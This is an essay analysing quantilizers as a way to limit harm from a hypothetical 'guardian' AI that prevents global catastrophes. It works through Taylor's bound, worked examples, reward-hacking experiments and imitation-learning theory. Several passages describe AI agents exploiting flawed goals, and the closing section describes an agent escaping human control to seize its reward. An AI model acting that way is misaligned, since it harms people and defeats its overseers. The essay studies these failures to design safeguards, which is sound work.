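# Choosing a base distribution of human actions for a role no human has held

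## Quantilization and the job of preventing global catastrophes

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the better ones, instead of always taking the best. The actions come from a probability distribution that the designers already trust, usually one that describes what people tend to do. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the idea in 2015. It is still more of a theoretical tool than a design that engineers could build.

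A quantilizer is only as safe as the distribution it draws from. For ordinary jobs, designers could start from records of people doing the job, such as stockbrokers' trades. But nobody has ever held some of the jobs people imagine for very capable AI, such as preventing every kind of global catastrophe everywhere. To build a quantilizer for that job, designers would have to start from the actions of people in some other job, which would include their bad habits as well as their good ones.

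### Why maximizing an imperfect goal is dangerous

The textbook ideal of a rational agent is the expected utility maximizer. Its designers write a utility function that scores every outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. This works well if the scores capture everything the designers care about, which they rarely do. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to win money on the stock market. Such an agent has no reason to avoid causing a market crash.

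*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, argues that more intelligence can make this problem worse. A program that learns a video game by earning reward for its score will play the game while it is weak, but if it gets good enough to find a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game. The paper also considers a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers might approve a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, but they might well object to a plan that spreads robotic laboratories, seriously damaging the biosphere. If the objective mentions only the cure, both plans can score well. Attempts to write "without doing anything drastic" into a formal objective usually end up rewarding something else that nobody wanted.

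The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks what you want tends to stop tracking it once you optimize hard for the measure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes four ways this happens. The easiest to handle is statistical disappointment. If you pick basketball players by height alone, you'll probably get a decent team, but not as good as you'd expect from their heights. Quantilizers are meant to address a worse kind, which Demski and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. The measure and the goal agree across the range of ordinary actions but diverge outside it, and strong optimization takes the agent outside that range. Weak optimization doesn't, so tests on a weak system may give no warning.

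In principle, an agent could correct for this by tracking how unsure it is about its own scores. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would be enough, because the agent searches for proposals that score well by its own estimates, and the winner of a very thorough search may score well because of a flaw in those estimates. They don't think a human judge could be trusted in that position either. The remaining option is to limit the search.

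### How a quantilizer works

Taylor's procedure has four steps:

1. List the actions the agent could take.
2. Weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The weighted list is the base distribution.
3. Rank the actions by expected utility.
4. Keep only the top fraction q of the base distribution, and pick one action at random from what remains, according to the weights.

The reference actor is the person or body whose conduct determines the weights in step 2. It can be real, such as a profession with good records, or imagined.

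The fraction in step 4 is a share of the probability, not of the items on the list. Suppose that 90% of traders would put their money in an index fund, 9.9% would research undervalued companies, and 0.1% would spread a false rumour that makes them rich and crashes the market. The rumour has the highest expected profit, followed by the research and then the index fund. A maximizer always spreads the rumour. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top 10% of the distribution, which consists of the rumour (0.1%) and the research (9.9%), so it spreads the rumour one time in a hundred. With q = 0.01 it does so one time in ten. With q = 0.001 only the rumour is left, so the quantilizer always spreads it, as a maximizer would.

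Taylor proved that, on average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm as acting on the base distribution directly, and a 0.01-quantilizer does at most 100 times as much, because a q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This limit applies even to harm that the utility function leaves out. MIRI reports that quantilization is the optimal strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

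The result is attractive because the designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good apple, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible by a faulty standard might end up choosing the rotten one.

Weighting actions by how likely humans are to take them also makes strange plans unlikely. A maximizer with a badly written goal of lowering cancer rates might give more people some other fatal disease. Hardly any human would do this, so the plan gets very little weight. An agent that aims only for "good enough" results could build a maximizer to get them, since that would be very effective. A quantilizer will seldom do this if the base distribution makes that step rare.

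MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Both are concerns for an agent tasked with preventing global catastrophes, which would make many decisions in a row, some with extremely high stakes.

### Proposals for a guardian

A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI whose only task is to prevent global catastrophes. Probably the best-known reason for wanting something like it is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. As the economist Robin Hanson quotes it in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, at some level of technology civilization will almost certainly be destroyed unless it leaves its present condition. In that condition, states can do little to prevent dangerous acts, the world can do little to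 govern itself as a whole, and people's motives vary widely.

Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment shows how those features combine. He imagines a world with different physics, where making a nuclear bomb takes only some glass, some metal and a source of electric current. Governments might ban all research in nuclear physics or try to eliminate one of the ingredients. Failing that, factions might fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could put together another bomb. Arguing that the hypothesis is true is not a primary purpose of Bostrom's paper, so the thought experiment is a reason to take guardians seriously but falls well short of proving that the world needs one.

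The idea of a guardian is older than the hypothesis. Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, was describing a "Sysop", short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer system. According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger's recollection of Yudkowsky's first public talk, the Sysop was to be a superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and prevent rogue AIs. The same post describes Yudkowsky as now urging a global ban on superintelligence. The post is one person's memory of an event more than twenty years earlier, but Yudkowsky's book *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), on the design of benevolent AI, has a section on the scenario. Yudkowsky also considers there whether an AI should acquire or use that much power, as well as how it should use it.

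Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) gives a more detailed proposal. His AI Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive contingent of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threaten its mission and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel also gives it positive duties, such as helping to abolish disease and scarcity, so its job is wider than that of a pure guardian AI.

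He argues for building it because nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology, and as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, while humans become less able to monitor what everyone is doing. He considers an AI Nanny a much easier engineering problem than an AI that would reliably bring about a good long-term future. He thinks the Nanny should be temporary because a permanent freeze on new technology would be undesirable. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) is less definite on this point, since the Nanny it describes might either delay the arrival of vastly superhuman AI or prevent it for good.

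The fourth premise looks the weakest. According to the wiki entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making any superhuman AI friendly. Goertzel concedes that specifying the Nanny's goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution. His partial remedies are to make the system open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals, and to inhibit it strongly from doing things that most humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. But the agent he sketches would still control the world's robots and pick whatever actions it calculates will best achieve its imperfectly specified goals, which makes it a maximizer or close to one.

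Taylor proposed quantilizers after both guardian proposals, for agents whose goals their makers can't fully specify. They look appealing here because a specification error would be especially dangerous in a guardian. But a quantilizer that draws on human actions would lose one defence of the guardian proposals. When critics worried that the Nanny would become a dictator, Goertzel replied that "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology and needn't hold for a machine. Yudkowsky likewise traced the fear of power to an innate human tendency to abuse it. If the people in the base distribution sometimes abuse power, a quantilizer can pick those abuses too, and it picks them more often if they score well.

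### What no human office has combined

The guardian's job covers the whole world, whereas even the most powerful head of government has authority over only one country. It also covers all hazards at once, including pathogens, nuclear weapons, rogue AI, and any new threats that emerge. Human institutions divide these hazards up, and different people know how to shut down a laboratory and how to persuade a general to stand down.

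Goertzel complains that regulatory agencies are too slow to keep pace with technology, and a guardian might also have just hours, or less, to act on a warning. Some people do make grave decisions that fast, such as a president who hears of an incoming missile, but they do so within a single domain and with plans that others drew up beforehand.

Finally, the guardian has no superior. Human officials nearly always have somebody above them, or at least a court or an electorate that can punish them later, and this shapes what they do even when nobody intervenes. An official's most natural response to an alarming report is often to pass it to a superior, which the guardian can't do. Goertzel's rule about majority opposition helps a little, but it requires the AI to predict what people would object to and doesn't give anyone the authority to overrule it.

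### A warning about a laboratory

Suppose a guardian AI receives a warning, possibly false, that a laboratory is close to releasing an engineered pathogen. The guardian is a quantilizer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose its base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely responses. Some are mild, such as telephoning the laboratory's director or asking the national health ministry to send inspectors. Others are drastic, such as sealing off the city or bombing the building. The utility function scores each response by how likely it is to stop the pathogen from spreading. With q = 0.01, the guardian ranks the responses by score, keeps the top ten, and picks one at random.

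Suppose one of the 1,000 responses is an air strike that the host country takes for an act of war, and the resulting war kills ten million people. The utility function has no term for wars, and the other 999 responses do no unintended harm. An agent that drew from the base distribution would order the strike one time in 1,000, for an average of 10,000 deaths. But bombing a laboratory is a fairly dependable way to close it, so the strike could easily rank in the top ten. In that case the guardian orders it one time in ten, for an average of a million deaths. Taylor's bound still holds, since the average number of deaths is exactly 100 times higher, but the bound allows a catastrophe when the average harm under the base distribution is already large.

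If the 1,000 responses came from gentler people, such as family doctors, the list would probably contain no air strike or other bombing. It might also contain nothing that closes the laboratory in time, in which case even the top ten responses would fail. The designers could lower q in the hope of better answers, but this can't add a good response to a distribution that lacks one. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that lowering q seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

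So it matters a great deal whose 1,000 responses these are. Demski and Garrabrant find quantilization appealing in some ways, since it lets designers rely on a class of actions without trusting each action in it. The first question they raise about it, and leave unanswered, is "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?"

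## What the cost guarantee requires of the base distribution

Taylor's bound is a multiple of the average harm from actions drawn from the base distribution. To promise that an agent will harm no more than a given number of people, designers have to work out that average from what they know about the people whose actions they copied. The proof of the bound shows how much they would need to know.

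### Where the bound comes from

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) for the probability that a quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer never takes an action that ranks below its cut-off, so Q(a) is zero for those. The actions above the cut-off have a total probability of at most q, and the quantilizer scales them up by dividing each one by q. One action may straddle the cut-off. It gets whatever probability is left over, which can't be more than D(a)/q. So for every action,

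Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let C(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the harm that the utility function fails to count, and suppose that it is never negative. The quantilizer's average hidden cost is the sum of Q(a) × C(a) over all actions. Because C(a) is never negative, replacing Q(a) with D(a)/q, which is at least as large, can't lower the sum. The new sum is 1/q times the base distribution's average hidden cost, so the quantilizer's average can't exceed that amount.

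Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns this into a condition that designers could try to check. A base distribution is k-adequate if the average hidden cost of its actions is at most k, and a quantilizer that uses it loses at most k/q to hidden costs on average. The idea is that a good teacher can leave things out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations include them. A surgeon might never tell her students to count the sponges before closing a wound, but they will learn to do it if she always does it herself.

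The condition limits only the average cost, so a single action can be arbitrarily harmful if it is rare enough. In the discussion under Jermyn (2022), *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from models that imitate people, one commenter says that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has a limit. The guarantee doesn't strictly require that, but the commenter has a point in practice. If costs can be arbitrarily large, the average may depend almost entirely on actions so rare that nobody has seen them.

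Other ways of staying close to human behaviour don't give the same protection. An agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for unusual actions will normally settle on one action and take it every time. If people take that action once in a million decisions, the agent has made it a million times likelier, along with any hidden harm it causes. Carey shows that an agent has no guarantee if it ever takes an action with zero probability under the base distribution, because the average harm under that distribution would be the same however harmful that action was.

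Developers of language models often limit the KL divergence from a reference model instead. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution departs from another. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never departs from its base distribution by more than about 4.6 nats. But a different agent under the same limit could take a one-in-a-million action a third of the time, with a divergence of only about 4 nats. That makes the action more than 300,000 times as likely, whereas the quantilizer can make it at most 100 times as likely.

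### Benefits that the utility function misses

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that no action does any good that the utility function omits. This assumption is easy to miss and probably false for a guardian.

In the laboratory warning example, there are 1,000 equally likely responses and q = 0.01. Suppose that 999 of them each save ten lives in a way that the utility function ignores, perhaps because friendly contact with laboratory staff makes them quicker to report accidents. The remaining response is an air strike that kills 9,990 people. These hidden effects average to zero under the base distribution, so k can be zero. But if the strike ranks in the top ten, the quantilizer orders it one time in ten. On average it then kills 999 people per decision and saves nine, a net loss of 990 lives from an apparently harmless base distribution.

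Carey's version of the theorem adds a term to account for this. If no action's hidden benefit is greater than c, the average loss is at most k/q + (1 − q)c/q. In the example, c is ten lives and the added term is 990 lives, so the average loss is as large as the bound allows.

When hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, Carey proves that the only strategy with any guarantee is to copy the base distribution exactly. Any other strategy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. The first might hide a huge harm and the second a huge benefit, and however large they are, the two could cancel out in people's own behaviour. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not, either plain imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer, depending on the numbers.

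A guardian's hidden benefits are limited because the world's population is finite, but the limit is too large to be useful. A diplomat who spends years keeping two nuclear powers on speaking terms might prevent a war that nobody ever learns was coming. If one such action can save a million lives that the utility function doesn't count, the extra term at q = 0.01 is 99 million lives. Catastrophe prevention looks like an especially bad case because its successes often go unnoticed. Designers would need a utility function that counts the benefits of this kind of work, or some reason to think that the reference actor does little of it.

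### Moving a record into a bigger job

Even if hidden benefits are negligible, k has to hold in the AI's job, and designers can only measure it in the job people did. Suppose officials make a certain mistake once in 1,000 decisions, and it harms 100 people each time. The average is 0.1 people per decision, so the bound at q = 0.01 is ten people per decision. A guardian that copies these officials makes the same mistake just as often, but because it has greater reach, each mistake harms ten million people. The average rises to 10,000 people per decision, and the bound rises to 1,000,000.

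*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method developers use to train language models on people's preferences, describes a case of extremal Goodhart. A model of those preferences can predict well on the responses it learned from but fail on the ones a system produces after developers train it to score well. Quantilization protects against shifts in which an agent chooses differently from the people it copies, by limiting the resulting increase in expected cost to a factor of 1/q. It does not protect against the same choice having worse consequences than it used to, so designers have to allow for that in k.

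Greater reach is probably easier to allow for than missing checks, since designers can at least estimate how many more people each decision would affect. Reference actors made their records under courts, superiors and often a free press, and the guardian may have none of these. If a superior countermands nine out of ten mistaken orders before they do damage, the officials look ten times safer on record than their orders were. Without a superior, the bound in the agency example would be 100 people per decision instead of ten, and with the guardian's reach as well, it would be ten million.

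Officials also behave differently because they know the checks are there. Some avoid drastic measures for fear of a court case or a newspaper story. A quantilizer partly inherits that restraint because drastic measures are rare in its base distribution, but it undoes the restraint wherever they score well. Other officials ask for more than they should because they expect somebody to say no. For example, a detective may apply for a doubtful search warrant and leave it to the judge to refuse. An agent that copies the detective but has no judge carries out the search. Adding a human reviewer would restore some of the protection, but review could take too long in an emergency, such as when a pathogen is about to escape.

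Establishing that k is small would also take an enormous record. If officials make 1,000 decisions without a disaster, the usual statistical rule lets you be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. For a disaster that harms ten million people, the average harm could still be as high as 30,000 people per decision, which gives a bound of three million at q = 0.01. Bringing the average below ten people per decision would require a rate below one in a million, and showing that would take about three million decisions without a disaster. It's hard to think of a human office that has made anywhere near that many comparable decisions about global catastrophes. Designers would therefore also need an argument for why the officials wouldn't cause such a disaster.

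### Whether people would ever do what works

Coverage, p, is the share of the base distribution made up of actions that would do the job. On the optimistic assumption that the utility function ranks all of those actions at the top, a quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q as long as q is at least as large as p. If one action in a million would work, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds one on average once in 10,000 decisions. To be sure of success, the designers need q to be one millionth, and then the hidden cost could be up to a million times k.

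Lowering q raises the chance of success, p/q, and the bound on hidden cost, k/q, in the same proportion, so the bound divided by the chance of success stays at k/p. When q reaches p, success is certain and the bound itself is k/p. Lowering q further raises the bound without making success more likely.

This gives a rough way to compare reference actors, and it doesn't always favour the gentlest. Suppose family doctors cause hidden harm to an average of 0.001 people per decision, and public health inspectors to 0.1. Suppose also that one in a million of the doctors' actions would contain an outbreak, compared with one in 1,000 of the inspectors'. When success is certain, the bound is 1,000 people harmed for the doctors and 100 for the inspectors. The doctors' guarantee is ten times worse, even though they do a hundredth of the harm per decision. These figures are invented, but the same happens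 whenever a cautious profession almost never does what the job requires.

Jermyn describes the same trade-off for quantilizers built on models that imitate human writing. A model that produces a single answer is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution. Drawing many answers and keeping the best helps with the chemistry, but it also favours answers from stranger and possibly more dangerous characters. Selecting the best millionth takes about a million draws, and Jermyn doubts that this can compete with training a bigger model. A commenter replies that quantilizers are useful where the base distribution is safe and light filtering is enough.

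For many tasks, designers have good reason to expect light filtering to be enough. If the task is to bend a piece of wire into a paperclip, they know a safe method exists because they could do it themselves, and there are probably many similar safe methods. They do not have this reason for the guardian's whole job, which no person has done or could do, but they do have it for some parts of the job, such as closing a laboratory or vaccinating a city.

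Limiting an agent to what people would do makes it safer, but also keeps it from achieving much more than people can. This limit holds even if every plan has some probability because people might conceivably do anything. A long plan may still be so improbable that no quantilizer with a tolerable q would ever carry it out.

MIRI mentions what Taylor calls targeted-impact quantilization as a possible way around the trade-off. The designers specify a restricted domain in which the agent must have little impact, but the agent may have a large impact elsewhere. Jermyn couldn't see how this escapes the trade-off, since the rule for choosing actions seemed unchanged. For a guardian, the domain is also hard to specify. Seizing power, starting a war and wrecking an economy would presumably all belong in it, but some effective responses to a catastrophe involve a little of each.

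### The actions at the top

A quantilizer chooses its actions only from the upper tail of the base distribution, the highest-ranked part, so most of what a reference actor does has no effect on it. With q = 0.01, if the reference actor is an agency that spends 99% of its time answering letters, the quantilizer will still never answer one unless doing so ranks in the top hundredth.

Suppose two agencies each make a mistake once in 1,000 decisions, and each mistake harms 100 people. One agency loses a file, and the other raids the wrong building. With the same k, both have the same bound of ten people harmed per decision. Losing a file does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so it ranks low and the quantilizer never does it. A raid looks effective and ranks high, so an agent modelled on the second agency could raid the wrong building once in ten decisions, and the harm would reach the full bound.

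So an official's reputation for decency, or an agency's average record, is weak evidence about how a quantilizer would behave. Designers would want to know what the official does in the one per cent of cases where they act most forcefully. These cases provide the fewest examples, and governments probably keep many of them secret.

Choosing q carefully helps only if the upper tail includes enough harmless actions. For the stock traders, plenty of harmless research ranks just below the rare false rumour, so a moderate q takes in mostly research. If every highly ranked action is harmful, no value of q will help, and the designers need a better utility function or a different reference actor whose effective actions do less damage.

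They could also discard the top of the ranking. That makes sense if they have reason to think the scores become less reliable towards the top. Taylor's guarantee doesn't provide such a reason, because it allows the harm to be anywhere in the ranking. In the laboratory example, discarding the top response would remove the air strike if it ranked first. If it ranked fifth, its probability would rise from one in ten to one in nine.

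### Many decisions in a row

The discussion so far has covered a single decision. If harms add up across decisions, and the average harm per decision under the base distribution is at most k, then the total harm over T decisions is at most T × k/q.

Combinations of actions are more worrying. Suppose an official facing a crisis asks for emergency powers one time in 100, suspends a court one time in 100 and postpones an election one time in 100. If these choices are independent, all three happen together once in a million crises. Now suppose each action makes up the top-ranked hundredth of its own decision, perhaps because it removes an obstacle to preventing the catastrophe. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that makes the three decisions separately will take all three actions every time, which makes the combination a million times more likely than under the base distribution. In general, over T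 separate decisions, this factor can grow to (1/q) to the power T.

An agent like this could take only actions that people take, yet combine them into a plan that no person would carry out. A reviewer who checks whether each action on its own looks human would find nothing wrong.

The designers could try to keep the overall factor down by using a larger q for each decision. To hold the factor to 100, they would need a q of about 0.63 over ten decisions and about 0.995 over 1,000, which is almost plain imitation. They could instead make one large decision at the start, ranking complete plans or policies and picking from the top fraction q. This keeps the factor at 1/q for the whole period, however many steps the plan contains. But the base distribution then has to consist of whole plans, so records of single decisions no longer suffice, and the designers need to know how people would have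 behaved over an entire career as guardian. Coverage also becomes harder to achieve, because a person has to have a reasonable chance of getting the whole plan right, not just each step.

In intermediate cases, the designers know that the total hidden cost is a sum of separate penalties, one for each situation the agent gets into. They can then limit how much more often the agent reaches any situation than people do, and a guardian could make many decisions without the factor multiplying at each step. It is doubtful that the harms of a lost democracy or a nuclear war can be added up this way.

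### Experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games and deliberately gave the agents a flawed goal in each:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finishing line quickly. The flawed goal rewarded it for being further to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay upright and move forward. The flawed goal rewarded it for leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the flawed goal was the game's own score. Carey wanted a high score too, but without a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers and earns points indefinitely.

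The base distributions came from 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. For each game, Carey trained one agent to imitate all the recordings, several quantilizers to imitate the top-scoring fraction of them, and one agent to maximize the flawed goal.

The maximizers did badly, as expected. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too generous if imitation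 counts as a baseline.

Of the three games, Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because its hidden effect can only be bad. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so the poor results in that game don't contradict the theorem. Lack of data might explain them. The top 1% of 3,835 recordings is about 38 games, but the top 1% of 380 is fewer than four, and in Video Pinball a smaller q didn't even reliably raise the score that the agent was selecting for. A guardian would have the same trouble if its designers had only a few hundred relevant human decisions. Errors in learning the base distribution add to the problem.

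These experiments date from 2019. A commenter on a newsletter post from the research organization Forethought calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. More recent evidence comes mainly from best-of-N, a closely related method in which a model produces N candidate answers and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. An answer can be picked only if it appears among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability. So N plays the same role as 1/q, and Taylor's argument gives the same kind of bound.

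Best-of-N fails in the ways quantilizer theory predicts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the problem to scoring programs that are accurate only on the model's typical answers, and proposes giving untypical answers lower scores. That might suit a chatbot, but a guardian may need an untypical answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in bad cases the loss grows at least as fast as the square root of N, so 100 times as many candidates can mean at least ten times the loss. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways the true quality of the answers can change as selection gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper offers methods for finding the best stopping point when quality rises and then falls, but a guardian's designers might find that point only after passing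 it.

The most concrete recent test is *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which applies best-of-N to robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured movements whose predicted scores were too optimistic. The researchers then fixed N at 75, roughly comparable to q = 0.013, and spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates rather than always taking the top one. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke safety rules in 10.3%. Some of the softer settings, which spread the choice more evenly, raised safe completion by about eight or nine points, although the softest lost most of that gain. Limited selection can therefore be worth having, but the unaided model already completed these tasks safely almost half the time,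 which is far better coverage than anyone should expect for a guardian.

Another line of work trains agents over many steps and penalizes them for departing from a trusted policy. One of its test cases is a simulated pandemic. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same simulation and gives the weights in the flawed goal: 10 for fewer infections, 0.1 for lighter restrictions, and 0.01 for smooth changes between levels of restriction. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports how agents scored on the true goal, where higher is better, under KL divergence penalties of very different strengths.

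Weak penalties gave poor, erratic scores, mostly between about −20 and −42. Strong penalties on unusual actions gave scores that hardly varied from about −12.3, probably because the agents did little more than copy the trusted policy. Strong penalties on reaching unusual situations gave slightly better scores, at best about −10.2. This fits the fact that small departures at each step can add up to a situation no person would have reached. But most of the improvement over the weakly penalized agents came from staying close to a policy that was already good at managing the simulated pandemic.

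## Predicting people in a situation none of them has faced

A quantilizer needs a probability for every action the reference actor might take. Records alone don't supply these, because situations seldom repeat exactly. Designers would have to train an imitation model on the records to predict what the reference actor would do next. Taylor's bound then limits harm relative to the model's predictions, even if they differ from what people would do. For a guardian, nearly all of those predictions would be about situations that no record covers.

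### Where the spread comes from

An excellent model of one health minister, shown the warning about the laboratory, might predict with 99.99% probability that she would telephone the laboratory's director. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then make the call at least 99% of the time, even if calling ranks below every other action, because the distribution contains almost no other actions to select from. A poor model would spread its probability over many responses, including some she might never choose, but the spread would reflect the model's ignorance and the quirks of its training more than anything about the minister.

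The minister could act at random on purpose, but somebody would first have to decide which actions to include and how likely to make each one, which means specifying the very distribution the designers were missing. The designers could also base the distribution on something other than human behavior, giving more weight to actions that hardly change what the agent could achieve on other goals. That might suit a household robot, but effective responses to a catastrophe tend to change a great deal.

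People often leave good plans untried because the plans never came to mind, not because they considered and rejected them. A model could therefore predict the minister's decision many times, each time from a slightly different starting state. She might read the options in another order, the room might be colder, or a random word might have just crossed her mind. The predicted decisions form the base distribution.

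This seems fine for many everyday choices, though it can go wrong even there. If the decision is whether to wear a jacket, predictions for a colder room are a poor guide to what to do in the actual one. The problem is worse for a guardian. A minister who has thought hard about air strikes and ruled them out will still rule them out if the room is colder. The few runs that end in a strike would mostly result from lapses, such as a misread report, and a quantilizer would favour those runs because strikes score well. The method also requires a model accurate enough to predict how a stray thought would affect her decision.

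Designers could get a spread of actions more simply by imitating a thousand ministers instead of one. Some of that variation is real, because ministers differ. But the model still has to predict what each of them would do as guardian, and the final probabilities combine the uncertainty in those predictions with the differences between ministers, without distinguishing the two.

### Solutions a model can't imitate

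A model of people may fail at a problem that the people themselves could solve. For example, a practised player nearly always solves a Sudoku puzzle with 50 empty cells. Suppose a model trained on her finished puzzles gives the right digit in each cell an 80% probability, without having learned her reasoning. If it fills in each cell independently, it gets the whole grid right about once in 70,000 attempts. A quantilizer using this model with q = 0.01 solves the puzzle about once in 700 attempts, even though its utility function recognizes a correct grid perfectly. It would need a q of about 1/70,000 to be sure of success.

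The quantilizer can only draw on the imitation, where correct Sudoku grids are rare. The computer may well have its own way to solve Sudoku, but the quantilizer can't use it.

So a good record of human success can overstate coverage, which depends on how often the model produces something that works. A diplomat might talk a general out of a launch by reasoning about what he fears. A model of her could produce telephone calls with her vocabulary and manners, but almost never the argument that changes his mind. The model could succeed thousands of times less often than she does.

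### KL divergence and its direction

The opposite error is more dangerous: a model can give some probability to harmful actions that the people it imitates would never take. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that maximize an imperfect utility function under a limit on KL divergence from an imitation of trusted people. It shows why this error might be hard to avoid, and why an agent that searches for high scores would exploit it.

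For two distributions P and R over the same actions, the KL divergence from P to R is

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/R(a)).

The KL divergence of P from R is the average, over actions drawn from P, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under P to its probability under R. For a quantilizer, that ratio is never more than 1/q, so its divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(1/q). A quantilizer with a q of about 1/22,000 therefore stays within a limit of 10 nats, but that KL limit alone is a weaker safeguard than the quantilizer.

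The order of P and R matters. Suppose the minister would never order an air strike, and the model predicts her perfectly except that it gives a strike a probability of one in 1,000. The divergence from minister to model is only about 0.001 nats, which suggests a very close imitation, but the divergence from model to minister is infinite because the model gives some probability to an action she would never take.

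Training normally reduces only the first of these. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, describes the usual method, which minimizes the divergence from expert to imitator by making the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. For safety, designers want a small divergence from agent to minister, which penalizes the agent for doing what she wouldn't. Cohen and colleagues prove that this divergence can be infinite no matter how small the agent's and the minister's divergences from the model are.

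Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability between two distributions. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, only the very highest-scoring actions become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. A KL limit at least rules out any action that is impossible under the base distribution, but a careful imitator treats very few actions as impossible.

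### Why a careful imitator rules out so little

The imitator in their proof is Bayesian. It starts with many weighted hypotheses about how the demonstrators (the trusted people) behave. After every recorded action, the hypotheses that predicted it well gain weight and the others lose it. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. Cohen and colleagues use a version called Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs and a program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length. No computer could run this in full, but it serves as a formal model of very careful, open-minded prediction that favors simple explanations.

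The argument then takes five steps:

1. Choose an event that has never happened in the records, such as an AI's appointment as guardian.
2. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrators and write a partner for it. The partner makes the same predictions until the event, and afterwards predicts that the demonstrators will do whatever scores best on the agent's utility function.
3. The partner is a longer program, because it also has to describe the event, the utility function, a search for high-scoring behaviour and the score to aim for. If this takes 20 extra bits, the partner starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
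4. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no record can count in favour of one over the other. The partner keeps its millionth however many records there are.
5. Every hypothesis has a partner like this. After the event, the partners together hold at least a millionth of the total weight, so the imitator gives the score-maximizing behaviour at least a millionth of the probability.

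These steps don't depend on the demonstrators' character. Even if none of the demonstrators would ever seize power, an imitator in a new enough situation would still give the power-seizing policy its share of the probability.

The imitator gives simple policies much larger parts of the share than complicated ones, with a policy whose description is ten bits shorter getting about 1,000 times the weight. Policies that come close to the maximum score are among the simple ones, because maximizing a score is short to describe, particularly when the utility function just adds up rewards. By contrast, a policy of behaving like a good minister except for one peculiar habit needs a description of the habit. The share therefore matters more than it would if the imitator divided it evenly among countless odd behaviours, most of them useless.

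An agent can take advantage of this with only modest divergence from the base distribution. Twenty bits are about 14 nats, so a limit of 14 nats on total divergence would allow the agent to follow the maximizing policy from the event onwards. It could also imitate people faithfully for years first, which adds no divergence, and switch when something new happens. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent is clever enough to find such a policy and that near-maximal scores are bad for people. They support the second assumption with the example of an agent that gets the most reward by escaping human control and fixing its own reward at the maximum.

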